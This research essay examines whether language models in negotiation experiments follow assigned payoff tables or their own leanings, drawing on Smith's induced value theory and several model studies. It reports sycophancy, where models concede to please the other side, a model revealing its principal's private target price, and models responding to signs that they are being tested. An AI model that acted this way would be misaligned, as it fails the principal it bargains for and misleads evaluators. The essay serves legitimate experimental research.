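# Induced and intrinsic preferences in negotiation experiments with language models

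## What a negotiating model is told to want, and what it is not told

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers now have two models, or a model and a person, negotiate a salary, a rent or a supply contract by exchanging messages until they settle or give up. Companies care about the results because an agent that bargains for a person or organisation (its principal) may commit that principal to whatever it signs. Economists and computer scientists also run the experiments to learn about the models themselves.

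In most of these experiments, the researcher gives the model written preferences before the first message. But models also show leanings when they are given no preferences. The best known is a tendency toward equal splits. The final deal may therefore reflect either the researcher's instructions or the model's own leanings.

### The parts of a negotiation prompt

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) prints in full the prompts, the text that each model receives before it acts. Two copies of a model negotiate a new employee's contract, one as the human-resources manager and the other as the candidate. Each prompt opens with role text, which describes who the negotiator is and what it wants. A payoff table then lists the points the negotiator earns for each possible term of the deal. The manager earns 4,800 points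 for a salary of $30,000 and 1,200 for one of $41,000, while the candidate earns more for a higher salary. The deal covers seven issues, and each side sees only its own table and may not reveal the numbers.

A negotiator's score is the plain sum of its points across the issues. If *x* is a complete contract and *xᵢ* the term agreed on issue *i*, then negotiator *a* earns

*Uₐ(x) = uₐ¹(x₁) + uₐ²(x₂) + … + uₐ⁷(x₇)*.

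The prompt also describes an outside option worth 4,500 points to each side. The manager has another applicant in reserve, and the candidate has another employer. That figure is the threshold, the lowest score at which a negotiator should accept a deal, because the outside option is worth more than any deal below it.

The two sides then take turns. On each turn, the model writes a message in ordinary language, attaches a machine-readable offer, and marks whether it accepts the other side's last proposal or takes the outside option. Once one side accepts, the researchers look up the agreed terms in the two tables and add up the points.

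The tables reward some deals far more than others. For example, two of the seven issues are vacation and starting date. Vacation is worth a lot to the candidate (4,000 points for ten days) and the date is worth little, while the reverse is true for the manager. If the two sides meet in the middle on both issues, with five days of vacation and a start on September 1, each earns 2,600 points from the pair. If the manager concedes all ten days and the candidate agrees to start on August 1, each earns 4,000, which is 1,400 more than from the seemingly fair split.

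In *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations*, Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-generation models negotiate a rental agreement. Each model wrote a private note to itself before every public message, and both sides received zero if even one issue was left unsettled. The researchers cast each model as an advisor to the landlord or the tenant, partly so that any personality a model might associate with "landlord" would not affect the results. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), each agent has a private weighted score over the features of a contract, which determines both how it ranks deals and its threshold.

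### Induced preference, intrinsic preference and leakage

Suppose a model plays a company that is negotiating with a town over a filter for its factory. The payoff table in the company's prompt has two lines: "no filter" earns 40 points and "strict filter" earns 0. The town's negotiator asks for the strict filter but will sign either version if the company holds out. The researcher runs the negotiation many times, and the company's model often agrees to the strict filter and scores nothing. (The case is invented, and deliberately bare.)

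An *induced preference* is a ranking of outcomes that the experimenter assigns to a participant through payoffs or role text. In the factory case, "no filter" ranks above "strict filter". The word "induced" comes from laboratory economics, where Smith's *Experimental economics* (1976) set out induced value theory for experiments with human subjects.

An *intrinsic preference* is a ranking of outcomes that a model's choices show when nobody has assigned it one. Researchers can look for one by running an unassigned baseline, in which the model faces the same options but receives no payoffs and no role. If the model is asked simply which filter the factory should have and keeps choosing the strict one, it has an intrinsic preference for the strict filter. The term does not imply that the model has feelings or is conscious.

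*Leakage* is a shift in an assigned role's choices away from what the assignment calls for and toward the model's intrinsic preference. Both parts are required. A model that misreads its payoff table and gives points away at random has departed from its assignment, but this isn't leakage because the errors don't systematically favor its intrinsic preference. A model whose intrinsic preference agrees with its table can't show leakage either, however strong that preference is.

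The factory result alone does not yet show leakage, because nobody has run the baseline or checked whether the model would also give up 40 points on something it has no view about. Two further controls help. In a payoff reversal, the researcher runs the negotiation twice with the points for the options swapped, to separate the effect of content from that of payoff. With neutral labels, the researcher replaces "strict filter" with a meaningless name, such as "option 2", which removes any leaning toward the content. Comparing the results lets the researcher estimate how much leakage there is, if any.

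### How much the prompt assigns

The factory company has a full payoff table, the strongest grade of assignment. Every possible deal has a number, so anyone can compute which of two deals the company should prefer and by how much. But role text usually accompanies the table, and the two can conflict. Sehgal and colleagues tell their manager to hire the candidate while "minimising employer cost" and maximising points. Yet the manager's table awards 1,800 points for the most generous training budget, $2,500, and nothing for a budget of $0. A model that argued for the zero budget would lose points while following the instruction to minimise cost. The cause would be a conflict within the induced preference rather than the model's own leanings.

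A role description without numbers specifies less of what the model should want. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), a comparison of language-model agents with older negotiating software, notes that the older agents had explicit utility functions, whereas a language model's is often only implicit in its prompt. Its example is "You are a savvy negotiator who values long-term relationships over short-term gain". This ranks the two goals but does not specify how much profit a good relationship is worth, so the model has to decide that for itself. Suppose the factory prompt said only that the company wants to keep its costs down. A model that agreed to the strict filter might have reasoned that a company on bad terms with its town will face higher costs later. The prompt does not settle whether this is leakage or a sensible reading of the role, so a researcher has no fixed point from which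 to measure a departure from the assignment.

An instruction about manner, such as "be tough", does not rank outcomes. If the prompt contains nothing else, the model has no induced preference, and whatever it pursues must come from somewhere else. More often, the prompt also includes a payoff table. In one condition, Sehgal and colleagues kept every table and outside option the same but reminded agents at each turn that the deadline was near and that they should "act with urgency". These pairs closed more deals than pairs without the reminder, and more than pairs who saw an exact countdown. The reminder did not change the preferences the agents were given, although one could object that urgency hints at a value for closing quickly, which slightly blurs the line between manner and preference. Describing an agent's ability can have almost no effect. When Davidson and colleagues described agents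 as awful or expert negotiators, average scores were 0.50 and 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.51 with no description, and the standard errors were larger than the differences.

A good part of the literature on models' economic preferences relies on a mixed case, such as the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other receives what the first one gives. The prompt in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) names $100 and another player, then asks "How would you like to divide the money?" The $100 looks like a payoff, and would be one for a person who could spend it, but the model is not told to want the money or that its score depends on how much it keeps.

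Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, report that most of the open models they tested divide such a sum close to evenly, where a purely self-interested agent would share nothing. They take this as a sign of inequality aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes. That inference requires that the model values the money. If it does not, giving away $50 is no sacrifice, and the even split may be little more than the customary answer to a familiar question. Cook and colleagues found references to known games and experiments in the models' written reasoning, and they accept that such knowledge confounds the result. Whichever reading is right, an even split here cannot be leakage, because the prompt assigned no ranking for the model to depart from.

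### Why "intrinsic" is an operational word

By the definition above, an intrinsic preference is a pattern in the choices a model makes when it has not been assigned a preference, whatever produced the pattern. This is a much weaker requirement than in ordinary English, where an intrinsic preference belongs to somebody's nature. Cook and colleagues state flatly that language models do not actually want anything, and measure their preferences in the weaker sense.

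Intrinsic preferences have two likely origins. One is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large amount of mostly human text. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, studied the ultimatum game, where the second player can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. They found that some models play selfishly, as textbook theory predicts, some give away well over half, and some play much as people do, offering fair shares and rejecting low ones. They suggest that the human-like pattern may come from training data dominated by human writing. The other origin is post-training, the later stage that makes a model an assistant with a settled manner and values. Developers reward caution, helpfulness and politeness at this stage, and Davidson and colleagues worried that the honesty it encourages might be a handicap in negotiation. A model's choices alone will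 rarely show which stage produced a given preference.

A preference can count as intrinsic even if someone deliberately trained it into the model. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments that differed in expected return and risk, without telling them how much risk to accept. All twelve were risk averse. The researchers then retrained one open model toward risk attitudes they had picked in advance, and its choices closely matched the targets. If another researcher tested that model with a neutral prompt, its risk attitude would count as intrinsic, because the term means only that the experiment's payoffs and role text did not assign the preference.

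Wording is the harder problem. Cook and colleagues found that the apparent fairness of their models weakened when they presented the division of money as a currency exchange. If changing the description changes the choice, there may have been no preference to begin with. Buchanan and Foster partly answer this doubt for choices about risk. Their models ranked investments fairly consistently, but the strength of the preference shifted when an option moved to another place in the menu or when a plainly worse third option was added. These shifts changed the choice itself only where the model was close to indifferent. If the same holds in the factory case, a strong preference for the strict filter should survive a change in the order of the options, while a weak one might not. But choosing between risky investments is very different from bargaining over a filter, and it is safest to report an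 intrinsic preference together with the prompts that brought it out.

### Reading a score as skill or as character

Researchers often treat a negotiation score as a measure of skill. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares models with a calculated rational bargainer in supply-chain negotiations, and finds that capability governs how much value they realise and how reliably they avoid contracts that leave them worse off. This is a reasonable way to judge an agent with a clear mandate, but it attributes every shortfall to a lack of ability. Davidson and colleagues ran games in which both sides could gain by trading one issue against another, and concluded from the low scores that models struggle to cooperate. When a model played against itself and reached a deal on purely opposed issues, the average score was mostly between 0.52 and 0.56. Two negotiators who halved every issue would each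 score exactly 0.5. Models that cannot find the trade and models that are drawn to equal splits would get much the same scores.

Test conditions also affect the score. In hiring negotiations run by Sehgal and colleagues, one OpenAI model closed 4% of its deals when it was told its time limit in seconds only once, at the start, and at least 98% when the limit was a number of turns. The payoff tables were identical. Someone who saw only the 4% figure might have concluded that the model was incompetent or stubborn.

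A high score under an assigned ranking is evidence that a model follows its payoff table, but it leaves the model's intrinsic preference open. Suppose the company's model had held out for "no filter" in every run and collected its 40 points each time. This would not show that the model is indifferent to pollution, because the researcher assigned the ranking. A model that would choose the strict filter every time without an assigned ranking could play the role in the same way.

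A principal needs a different remedy under each reading. If the company's model gives up the 40 points because it bargains badly, a more capable model may well fix the problem. But if the cause is leakage, a more capable model with the same leaning might agree to the strict filter just as often and argue for it better.

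## Induced value theory, and whether its conditions hold for a language model

A payoff table is a fair standard for judging a negotiator only if the negotiator wants the points. Economists had already met this problem with human subjects. A student who plays a buyer in a laboratory market has tastes of her own that the experimenter can't observe. Smith's solution, in *Experimental economics* (1976), was to pay her in a way that lets the experimenter ignore her tastes. The argument depends on several conditions, and it is far from obvious that they hold for a language model, which nobody pays.

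### How payment makes a buyer's tastes irrelevant

Smith begins with a postulate called nonsatiation. If a person can choose at no cost between two alternatives that differ only in how much money they yield, she will always choose the larger amount. Her utility *U(M)* therefore rises with the amount of money *M*. The postulate doesn't specify how fast it rises, so it covers both a subject who badly needs ten dollars and one who cares about them only slightly.

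The experimenter then creates demand for a worthless item by giving each buyer a schedule *R(q)*, the total cash the experimenter will pay her for *q* units bought in the laboratory market. She pays the market price *p* for each unit and keeps the difference, *R(q) − pq*.

Suppose a buyer's schedule pays her $5 for the first unit, $4 for the second and $3 for the third. At a price of $3.50, she earns $1.50 if she buys one unit, $2.00 if she buys two and $1.50 if she buys three, so she buys two. A richer buyer with the same schedule may care much less about the extra 50 cents, but she still buys two because she also prefers more money to less.

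The general case works in the same way. Buyer *i* chooses *q* to maximise

*Uᵢ[Rᵢ(q) − pq]*.

At the best quantity, the derivative of this expression is zero:

*[Rᵢ′(q) − p] · Uᵢ′ = 0*.

Here *Uᵢ′* is the utility of one more dollar. Nonsatiation guarantees that it is positive, so we can divide by it to get *Rᵢ′(q) = p*. The buyer keeps buying until the next unit brings in exactly what it costs. Solving for *q* gives her demand at every price, which does not depend on *Uᵢ*. Since the experimenter wrote the schedules, he can add up the demands of all the buyers and the supplies of all the sellers, and calculate before anybody trades where the price should settle.

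*Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* (Smith, 1980) extends the argument to choices between two goods. If a table gives total receipts for each combination of the two, the rate at which a subject will give up one good for the other is the ratio of their marginal receipts. Her utility for money doesn't affect this rate, because it multiplies both the top and the bottom of the ratio and cancels. A payoff table in a negotiation relies on the same cancellation. In the hiring negotiation of Sehgal and colleagues, a candidate who wants points should trade the date for the vacation, however much she values each point.

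Smith answers the possible objection that induced value is artificial by arguing that a share or a bond is also worth something only because of what its holder can claim. A subject who holds the laboratory good can claim cash from the experimenter. Without that right, she would have no more reason to buy the good than an investor would have to buy stock that carried no claim on the company.

The cancellation requires certainty. If the buyer faces a gamble, how fast her utility rises matters again, because it determines how much risk she will accept. Bargaining is risky because a tough offer may win a better deal or lose the deal altogether.

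### What can come between the payment and the choice

Smith qualified the word "costless" because trading takes attention and effort. In one case he gave in 1976, theory predicted that subjects would trade 20 units, but they traded only 17 or 18. The last units bring the least profit, so a trader may well decide that they aren't worth the trouble. The usual remedy is a small commission. In the markets described in his 1980 paper, Smith paid every buyer and seller five cents per trade on top of any profit.

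He also considered whether an experimenter could leave out the cash and ask subjects to act as if the profits were real. People take some pleasure in winning points, and if that pleasure rises with the points, it favors the same choices as money would. But he called values induced this way weak and erratic, and the 1980 paper adds that the results are more likely to vary with the experimenter, the group of subjects and the complexity of the task. By this classification, every negotiation between language models is role-play.

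Smith also advised against giving the good a real name such as "wheat", because subjects may then bring in what they know or feel about wheat, and the schedule no longer controls what the good is worth to them. The factory case from the previous section deliberately breaks this rule with its "strict filter".

The last qualification, that a subject may care what the other people in the room earn, is the most relevant to bargaining. Smith compared markets with an equilibrium price of $3.10. When traders knew only their own values, the mean price in the fourth trading period was $3.14 in one market and $3.10 in another. When traders knew everyone's values, it was $3.37. The payments were just as real, but traders could now see each other's gains. Three prices are weak evidence, but Smith (2002), in *Method in Experiment*, reports that complete information slowed the approach to equilibrium in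 a set of eight earlier experiments.

These qualifications later became formal conditions in Smith's *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science* (1982). Smith observed that economists had made only a few attempts at a theory of laboratory experiments, and he proposed one. Healy's lecture slides, *ExpEcon Methods* (2026), summarise its conditions. Nonsatiation remains the first. *Saliency* requires that a subject's actions determine her reward and that she understands how they do so. A fee for turning up doesn't qualify, because she receives it whatever she does. *Dominance* requires rewards large enough to outweigh her private costs and values, such as the effort of trading. *Privacy* requires that each subject see only her own payoffs. A further condition, *parallelism*, concerns whether results hold outside the laboratory.

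Healy asks his students whether an experimenter should want to shut out concern for others. The answer depends on the research question. An experimenter testing a theory of markets wants to exclude that concern, but one studying what people are like would be excluding the thing they set out to study. Researchers who experiment on language models face the same choice, because a model's preference for equal splits can interfere with some experiments and be the finding in others.

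### Bargaining over lottery tickets

*Game-Theoretic Models and the Role of Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1979) reports the classic case of fairness influencing a negotiation with assigned payoffs. Two people bargained over how to divide a set of lottery tickets. Each person's share of the tickets was her chance of winning her own cash prize, and neither won anything if they failed to agree.

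The tickets solve the problem of risk. Give a player's utility the value 1 if she wins her prize and 0 if she doesn't. If she holds a share *s* of the tickets, her expected utility is

*s · 1 + (1 − s) · 0 = s*.

A cautious player and a reckless one therefore both want as many tickets as they can get, whatever the size of the prize. A theory based only on the players' utilities should predict the same agreement whether the two prizes are equal or very different, and whether or not the players know each other's prizes.

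When each bargainer knew only her own prize, pairs tended to divide the tickets about equally. When both knew both prizes and the prizes differed, agreements shifted toward giving more tickets to the player with the smaller prize, which brought the two players' expected winnings closer together. If one prize is worth three times the other, equal expected winnings require a split of 75 to 25. The player with the larger prize gave up some of her chance of winning, although her assigned payoff gave her no reason to do so.

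A standard theory of self-interested bargaining predicts an equal division of the tickets, but that division is also fair on the only scale that both players could see. The experiment therefore doesn't quite show that privacy stops players from caring about fairness. They may still have followed a norm of equality, but applied it to tickets instead of dollars.

When two models negotiate and each sees only its own payoff table, neither can tell whether a deal gives both sides the same number of points. Private tables therefore guard against models aiming for equal points. They don't stop models from meeting in the middle on every issue, because both models can see the terms and don't need to know each other's points to do this.

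### An instruction in place of a payment

A language model has no use for money and keeps nothing when the conversation ends, so on a strict reading the nonsatiation condition does not hold.

There is still a good argument for using induced values with language models. In Smith's derivation, money serves only to make the subject rank outcomes as the experimenter intends. The derivation assumes only that when two outcomes differ in nothing but the reward, the subject chooses the one with the larger reward. The reward doesn't have to be cash, and the subject doesn't have to enjoy it. Post-training has made models follow instructions, so a prompt that tells a model to maximise its points may produce this behaviour. If it does, the rest of the derivation holds, and the model's choices should follow the payoff table.

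Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*. They argue that experimenters pay people largely to get truthful answers, and that a model has less reason to answer untruthfully because it may have no utility function of its own to conceal. They conjecture that models will behave much the same without the hypothetical payment in the prompt.

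The researchers also tested this on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and small versions of Llama and Qwen. In one task, the model divided 100 points between two assets, each with its own rate of return. Only one asset would pay, and each was equally likely to be the one. The model did this 25 times with changing rates. In the prompt, the researchers told it that one of the 25 decisions would determine its payoff and that it should maximise that payoff. They scored how consistent the 25 choices were. A score of 1 means the choices are consistent with maximising some stable utility function, and lower scores mean they contradict one another. Removing the payment scheme lowered GPT-4o's score by 0.004 and had no substantial effect on any of the models.

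This is weaker support than it looks, because the index measures only whether a model's choices are consistent with some goal, whatever that goal is. A model that ignored the rates of return and put 50 points in each asset every time would get a perfect score, because its choices would match those of an investor with logarithmic utility. The result does suggest that a fictional payment isn't what keeps a model's choices consistent, but it doesn't show whether the payoffs in the prompt influenced them.

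Users have long advised one another that a chatbot works harder if it is promised money or threatened. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompting Science Report 3* by adding such promises and threats to difficult exam questions. On average the additions made little difference to accuracy, although they raised it on some questions and lowered it on others. This is evidence against the idea that a model works for money, but it has little bearing on payoff tables. A payoff table ranks the possible deals, and a model can follow that ranking whether or not it values the points. A tip for a right answer gives the model no new ranking, because the model was presumably trying to pick the right answer already.

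The main objection to the argument from instructions is that following an instruction is different from responding to an incentive. A paid subject who likes wheat loses real money each time she acts on that preference, and the experimenter can increase the loss, but a model that departs from its payoff table loses nothing. Its points are text in a prompt, and they compete with other text in the prompt and with habits from training. No exchange rate determines which of these will prevail. Some models have even rejected the premise in their replies. Wang and colleagues quote one from earlier research in which the model said it could not "accept tokens as payment".

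Language models also obey text that the experimenter never meant as an instruction. People do this too. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which the sentence "Note that he relies on you" made human subjects more generous. A model trained to be helpful may treat such a sentence as a request. If it then concedes in a negotiation, the researcher can't easily tell whether it dropped its assignment or treated the sentence as part of it.

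The best reply is that payment doesn't guarantee that the conditions hold for people either. Smith treats the assumption that payoffs are "adequate" as an auxiliary hypothesis, a background assumption that experimenters question when a result surprises them and then check with further experiments. Nonsatiation is a claim about what subjects choose, so experimenters can test it by observing the choices of people or models. If it holds for a model, the model's choices should follow when the experimenter changes which deal earns the most, but not change when he changes only the units in which the table states the points.

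This reply seems right to the extent that someone does the checking. We can't assume in general that a table in the prompt has induced the preference it describes, because a model might pass the check with one prompt and fail it with another.

### Multiplying every payoff by the same number

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, ran the check on units. They used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The prompt describes a criminal interrogation and states the outcomes as penalties that the player should minimize. If both cooperate, each gets a penalty of 2, and if both defect, each gets 6. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets 10.

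The researchers multiplied all four penalties by the same number, using ten multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000, so the worst penalty ranged from 0.1 to 10,000. The ranking of the options and the ratios between penalties stayed the same, so a player who cares only about the penalties should behave the same way at every scale. Theory therefore predicts an effect of exactly zero, which is unusually precise for a behavioural experiment.

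Five commercial models played ten-round games against copies of themselves, in five languages and without exchanging messages. Each prompt contained one line of role text, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The researchers recorded 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions. Each model's behavior varied across the ten scales. The middle columns below give each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates. The last two show how many percentage points more often the model cooperated with the cooperative line in its prompt than with the selfish one.

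| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Effect of "cooperative", no penalty above 1 | Effect of "cooperative", larger penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and cooperated in the great majority of decisions at ordinary scales. GPT also became more cooperative as the penalties grew, while Qwen became slightly less so. Averaging the models hides much of the effect because they changed in different directions. The pooled cooperation rate changed by only 15 percentage points across the scales, compared with 64 for Grok alone.

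Predicting that the units have no effect assumes the player cares only about the penalties, as Han and colleagues point out. The story and the line of role text don't grow with the penalties, so if being "cooperative" carries some fixed weight, it should matter more when the penalties are small. The size of the effect in the table fits this idea, since it is larger at small penalties for every model, though only barely for Claude. But the direction doesn't fit, because with small penalties all five models cooperated *less* when the prompt called them cooperative.

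In an interrogation, a "cooperative" suspect can be one who cooperates with the police, and a model that took the word in this sense might defect in order to play its part. This misreading of the role text might help to explain why the effect is reversed at every scale for Qwen and Grok, but it wouldn't explain why Claude and Gemini switch direction once the penalties are larger. Han and colleagues suggest several explanations, including how models process fractions, differences in post-training, and a garbled version of how people respond to stakes, learned from text. Their design can't distinguish between these.

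The results are also hard to reconcile with dominance. In Smith's account, private costs and values stay the same size as the reward grows, so a larger reward should bring behaviour closer to what would be best if only the reward mattered. In a game with a known last round, the textbook answer is to defect throughout, because defecting is best in the last round, which leaves no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Grok and GPT moved away from this answer as the penalties grew. The textbook answer isn't the only defensible one, since a player who expects a partner to return favours has a reason to cooperate in the early rounds. But in all five models, a player's choice depended more on its own previous move than on its partner's, which makes a careful policy of returning favours less likely.

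It is unclear how far this result applies to negotiations, because the experiment involved no bargaining and three of the five models are the small versions of their families. Larger models may handle units better. The biggest changes came at the lowest multipliers, where the penalties are fractions, and the researchers found no consistent pattern at multipliers of 1 or more. Many negotiation payoff tables use points in the hundreds or thousands, which are well above the fractional range, but some give each issue a weight between 0 and 1 and so fall within it.

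The study doesn't directly measure intrinsic preferences. Every player had a set of penalties and a line of role text, so there was no baseline without assigned preferences, and Han and colleagues list the lack of a condition without numbers as a limitation. They measured how closely models follow the preferences they are assigned. If a change of units can move a model's cooperation by 64 points, a researcher who sees a model depart from its payoff table at one scale can't assume that the content of the options caused the departure.

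### The remaining conditions inside a prompt

Saliency requires that the subject understand how its choices lead to rewards. A model can lose track of its payoff table even after reading it. When Wang and colleagues gave their models all 25 investment decisions in a single prompt instead of one at a time, Qwen's consistency on the tasks with risky assets fell from 0.980 to 0.739 and Llama's from 0.953 to 0.841, while the two larger models hardly changed. The two small models also scored lower when they had to pick from a list of 21 allocations instead of writing their own numbers.

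These failures resemble the effect of effort on Smith's traders, who found the last few units too much trouble to trade, but the cause is presumably different. An awkward layout can make a small model lose points, and in a negotiation over seven issues, such a model might well give away points in a way that looks like generosity. Smith's commission wouldn't help, because the model isn't weighing effort against reward. It makes more sense to simplify the task, or to ask the model before the first offer what a given contract would earn it.

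An experimenter who doubts that the rewards are large enough for human subjects can pay them more. The nearest equivalent for a model is to write larger numbers in the prompt, which has worked poorly. When Wang and colleagues multiplied the stakes by 10, 100 and 1,000, Qwen's consistency on the risky assets fell from 0.980 to 0.932, 0.899 and 0.802 respectively. Apart from retraining the model to follow payoffs, researchers have no established way to make the points matter more to it, so dominance is the least well supported of the conditions.

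Meaningful option names weaken privacy as well as bringing in associations of their own. The researcher can put each side's table in a separate prompt, but a model playing an employer has learned in training that candidates usually want higher salaries and more vacation. It can guess much of the other side's ranking without seeing the numbers, and may give weight to its guesses. Smith's traders dealt in an abstract good, and nothing about it revealed what it was worth to anyone else.

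Wang and colleagues draw seven guidelines for economic experiments on models from their findings. They recommend using the default temperature (which controls how random a model's output is) with a fixed random seed, and avoiding personas unless the research question needs them. Prompts should describe a payment scheme the way instructions for human participants would, and should include examples and comprehension questions when the task is complex. Researchers should ask a series of questions one at a time, let the model answer freely where possible, and report how many answers were unusable.

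The advice about personas rests on two findings. Telling a model that it was, for example, a journalist or elderly never significantly changed its consistency in the investment and sharing tasks. In games that involve fairness, trust and risk, such descriptions significantly changed the model's decisions in 35.7% of the comparisons. A few words of role text can therefore change a model's choices without making them less consistent. Negotiation experiments can rarely avoid role text, because each party needs a role, such as landlord. Researchers should treat that text as part of the assignment even when it states no goal.

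The advice about payment is harder to carry over. Wang and colleagues recommend a payment scheme so that results are comparable with those from human subjects. Of the twelve earlier studies they reviewed, four described a hypothetical incentive, six didn't, and two did so only for some tasks. A common standard is welcome for comparing models with people, but a researcher trying to separate induced from intrinsic preferences needs runs with and without the scheme, because including it every time would hide the difference being studied.

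Either kind of study can easily include a test of whether the scale of the payoffs matters. The researcher multiplies the thresholds and every entry in both payoff tables by ten, then runs the negotiation again. The same deals are available, and each side should rank them as before. If the agreed terms shift by more than they do between repeated runs at the original scale, the tables have not fully determined the models' preferences, and a concession at either scale is poor evidence of an intrinsic preference for the deal's content.

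## How leakage can be told apart from error, convention and obedience

Suppose the factory company's model passes the check on units. It agrees to the strict filter in a quarter of its negotiations, whether "no filter" earns 40 points or 400. A preference for clean air would explain those concessions, but so would eight other explanations. The model may have made a mistake, stayed close to the first offer or split the difference out of habit. It may have given way to a persistent speaker, imitated how a company typically behaves, avoided bluffing, done what the prompt asked, or responded to signs that it was being tested. To tell these explanations apart, the researcher has to change something other than the size of the points.

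### Mistakes, including the researcher's

In the factory case, the only wrong answer is the strict filter, so whenever the model misreads its table, the mistake looks like concern for the town's air. Researchers can recognise errors of arithmetic or planning because their frequency depends on how difficult the task is. These errors become more common when the deal has more issues, and rarer when the model has to work out what a contract earns before it replies. If the researcher swaps the points so that "no filter" becomes the wrong answer, they occur about as often as before.

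Longer scales have the same problem at their ends. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models play characters in 40 stories cut off partway. A judge model placed each choice on a five-step scale of force: yield, hold, press, oppose, or cross a line through threats, theft and the like. When the role called for crossing a line, the action fell short 20% of the time, compared with 3% when the role called for pressing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model limits how far a character will go.

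No action can be more forceful than the top step, so every miss there counts as caution. One step lower, where the role required open opposition, 8% of actions were too mild and about 7% were too forceful. Where the role required yielding, a third of the actions were too forceful. Random misses would produce much the same pattern, so these figures alone are weak evidence of a cautious leaning.

Some errors come from the researchers rather than the model. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) used a program to search the transcripts of two small Llama models for agreements. In one set of 30 negotiations, the program counted three failures, but when the researchers read those transcripts, they found clear agreements in two. One lacked the word "ACCEPT", which the program required, and the other had it on the wrong line. In separate auctions, the program at first recorded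 a numbered step in a model's reasoning as its bid. After the researchers fixed this and ran the auctions again, the model bid its true value all 30 times.

### First offers and equal halves

A first offer can anchor a negotiation, pulling the final deal toward it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, opening offers shaped the agreements more than the assigned weights did. The town opens by asking for the strict filter, so a model anchored by that offer and a model that favors the filter would reach the same deal. The researcher can tell them apart by writing the opening offer herself and varying it, because the deal changes with the offer only if the model is anchored.

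A habit of splitting things in half is harder to recognise because it looks like fairness. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o gave away $50 of $100 in all 100 runs. Yet as the second player in the ultimatum game, who can reject the offer, it was willing to accept $1 every time. A strong dislike of unequal shares should have led it to refuse. Both choices fit a general wish for both players to do well, but they also fit a habit of answering "half" to any question about division.

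In a game where players pay into a common fund, DeepSeek-V3 always paid in half its money. In the standard version, a selfish player pays in nothing, and the group does best if everyone pays in everything. The model also mostly chose to open 50 of 100 boxes when one of them hid a bomb that would wipe out its winnings. Opening 50 maximises the expected winnings, so that choice could equally come from a calculation.

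A researcher can detect a habit of settling on the midpoint by moving it. Suppose the deal allows filters of grades 1 to 5, and the parties keep settling on grade 3. If she replaces grades 1 and 2 with grades 6 and 7, parties with this habit will move to grade 5, while parties that lean toward grade 3 will still choose it. Stating prices in another currency tests for a habit of choosing round numbers in the same way.

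### Pleasing the other speaker, or the prompt

The town asks for the strict filter, so a model that prefers the filter and a model that tends to please will make the same concession. There are good reasons to suspect the tendency to please. Albayaydh and Zhao point to sycophancy, the tendency of models trained on human ratings to match what the other speaker believes or wants. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) attributes bargaining failures to training that rewards agreeableness. The tendency can persist when a model is given a different role. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) cites several studies in which models told to speak as a customer stayed more polite and cooperative than the customers they were imitating.

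A model may concede readily even when it bargains over a price, where there is little content for it to favor. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes a small model that haggled over Craigslist listings as the buyer. Before any special training, it made only 3% of its opening offers below its own target price, then moved quickly toward the seller's price. It mentioned its private target in 52.7% of its messages. The model has no obvious reason to like a higher price, so a wish to accommodate the seller or a lack of skill more naturally explains this behavior.

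A researcher can expose agreeableness by reversing the request, so that the town asks for "no filter", perhaps because it fears for jobs, while the company's payoff table rewards the strict filter. An agreeable model will then drift toward "no filter", but a model that favors the strict filter has no reason to.

Another option is to vary the other side's tone while keeping its offer the same. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) makes this possible because a program sets the other side's decision and price, and a language model only puts them into words, in a polite, neutral or tense tone. But the tone partly depends on the kind of opponent and on how the bargaining is going, so a sensible negotiator should pay attention to it. To isolate agreeableness, a researcher would have to pick the tone at random.

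Sometimes a model compromises because its prompt contains an instruction to do so. In one condition, Albayaydh and Zhao told their agents to "negotiate a division you both find acceptable". The agents had two goods to divide, with 100 units of each. One agent earned 2 points per unit of the first good and 1 per unit of the second, and the other agent had the reverse values. Together they could earn a maximum of 400 points if each took all of the good it valued more, and 300, or 75% of the maximum, if they halved both goods. The two models' completed deals averaged 75.3% and 76.1% of the maximum.

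It is tempting to conclude that the agents split everything equally, but the average doesn't show this. If the first agent gets a share *s* of the first good and *t* of the second, the pair earns

*(3 + s − t) / 4*

of the maximum. This equals 75% whenever *s* and *t* are the same, even if one agent takes nine tenths of everything. And if the agents did split equally, they may only have been following instructions, since an equal split is an obvious way to make a division acceptable to both.

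Obedience of this kind should disappear when the prompt asks each agent to maximise its own points. Albayaydh and Zhao instead added a formal protocol for offers and replies. The larger model's average rose to 83.5%, while the smaller model's barely changed, at 75.8%. The protocol changed too much at once to isolate the effect of the original wording.

### Stereotypes, honesty and the suspicion of a test

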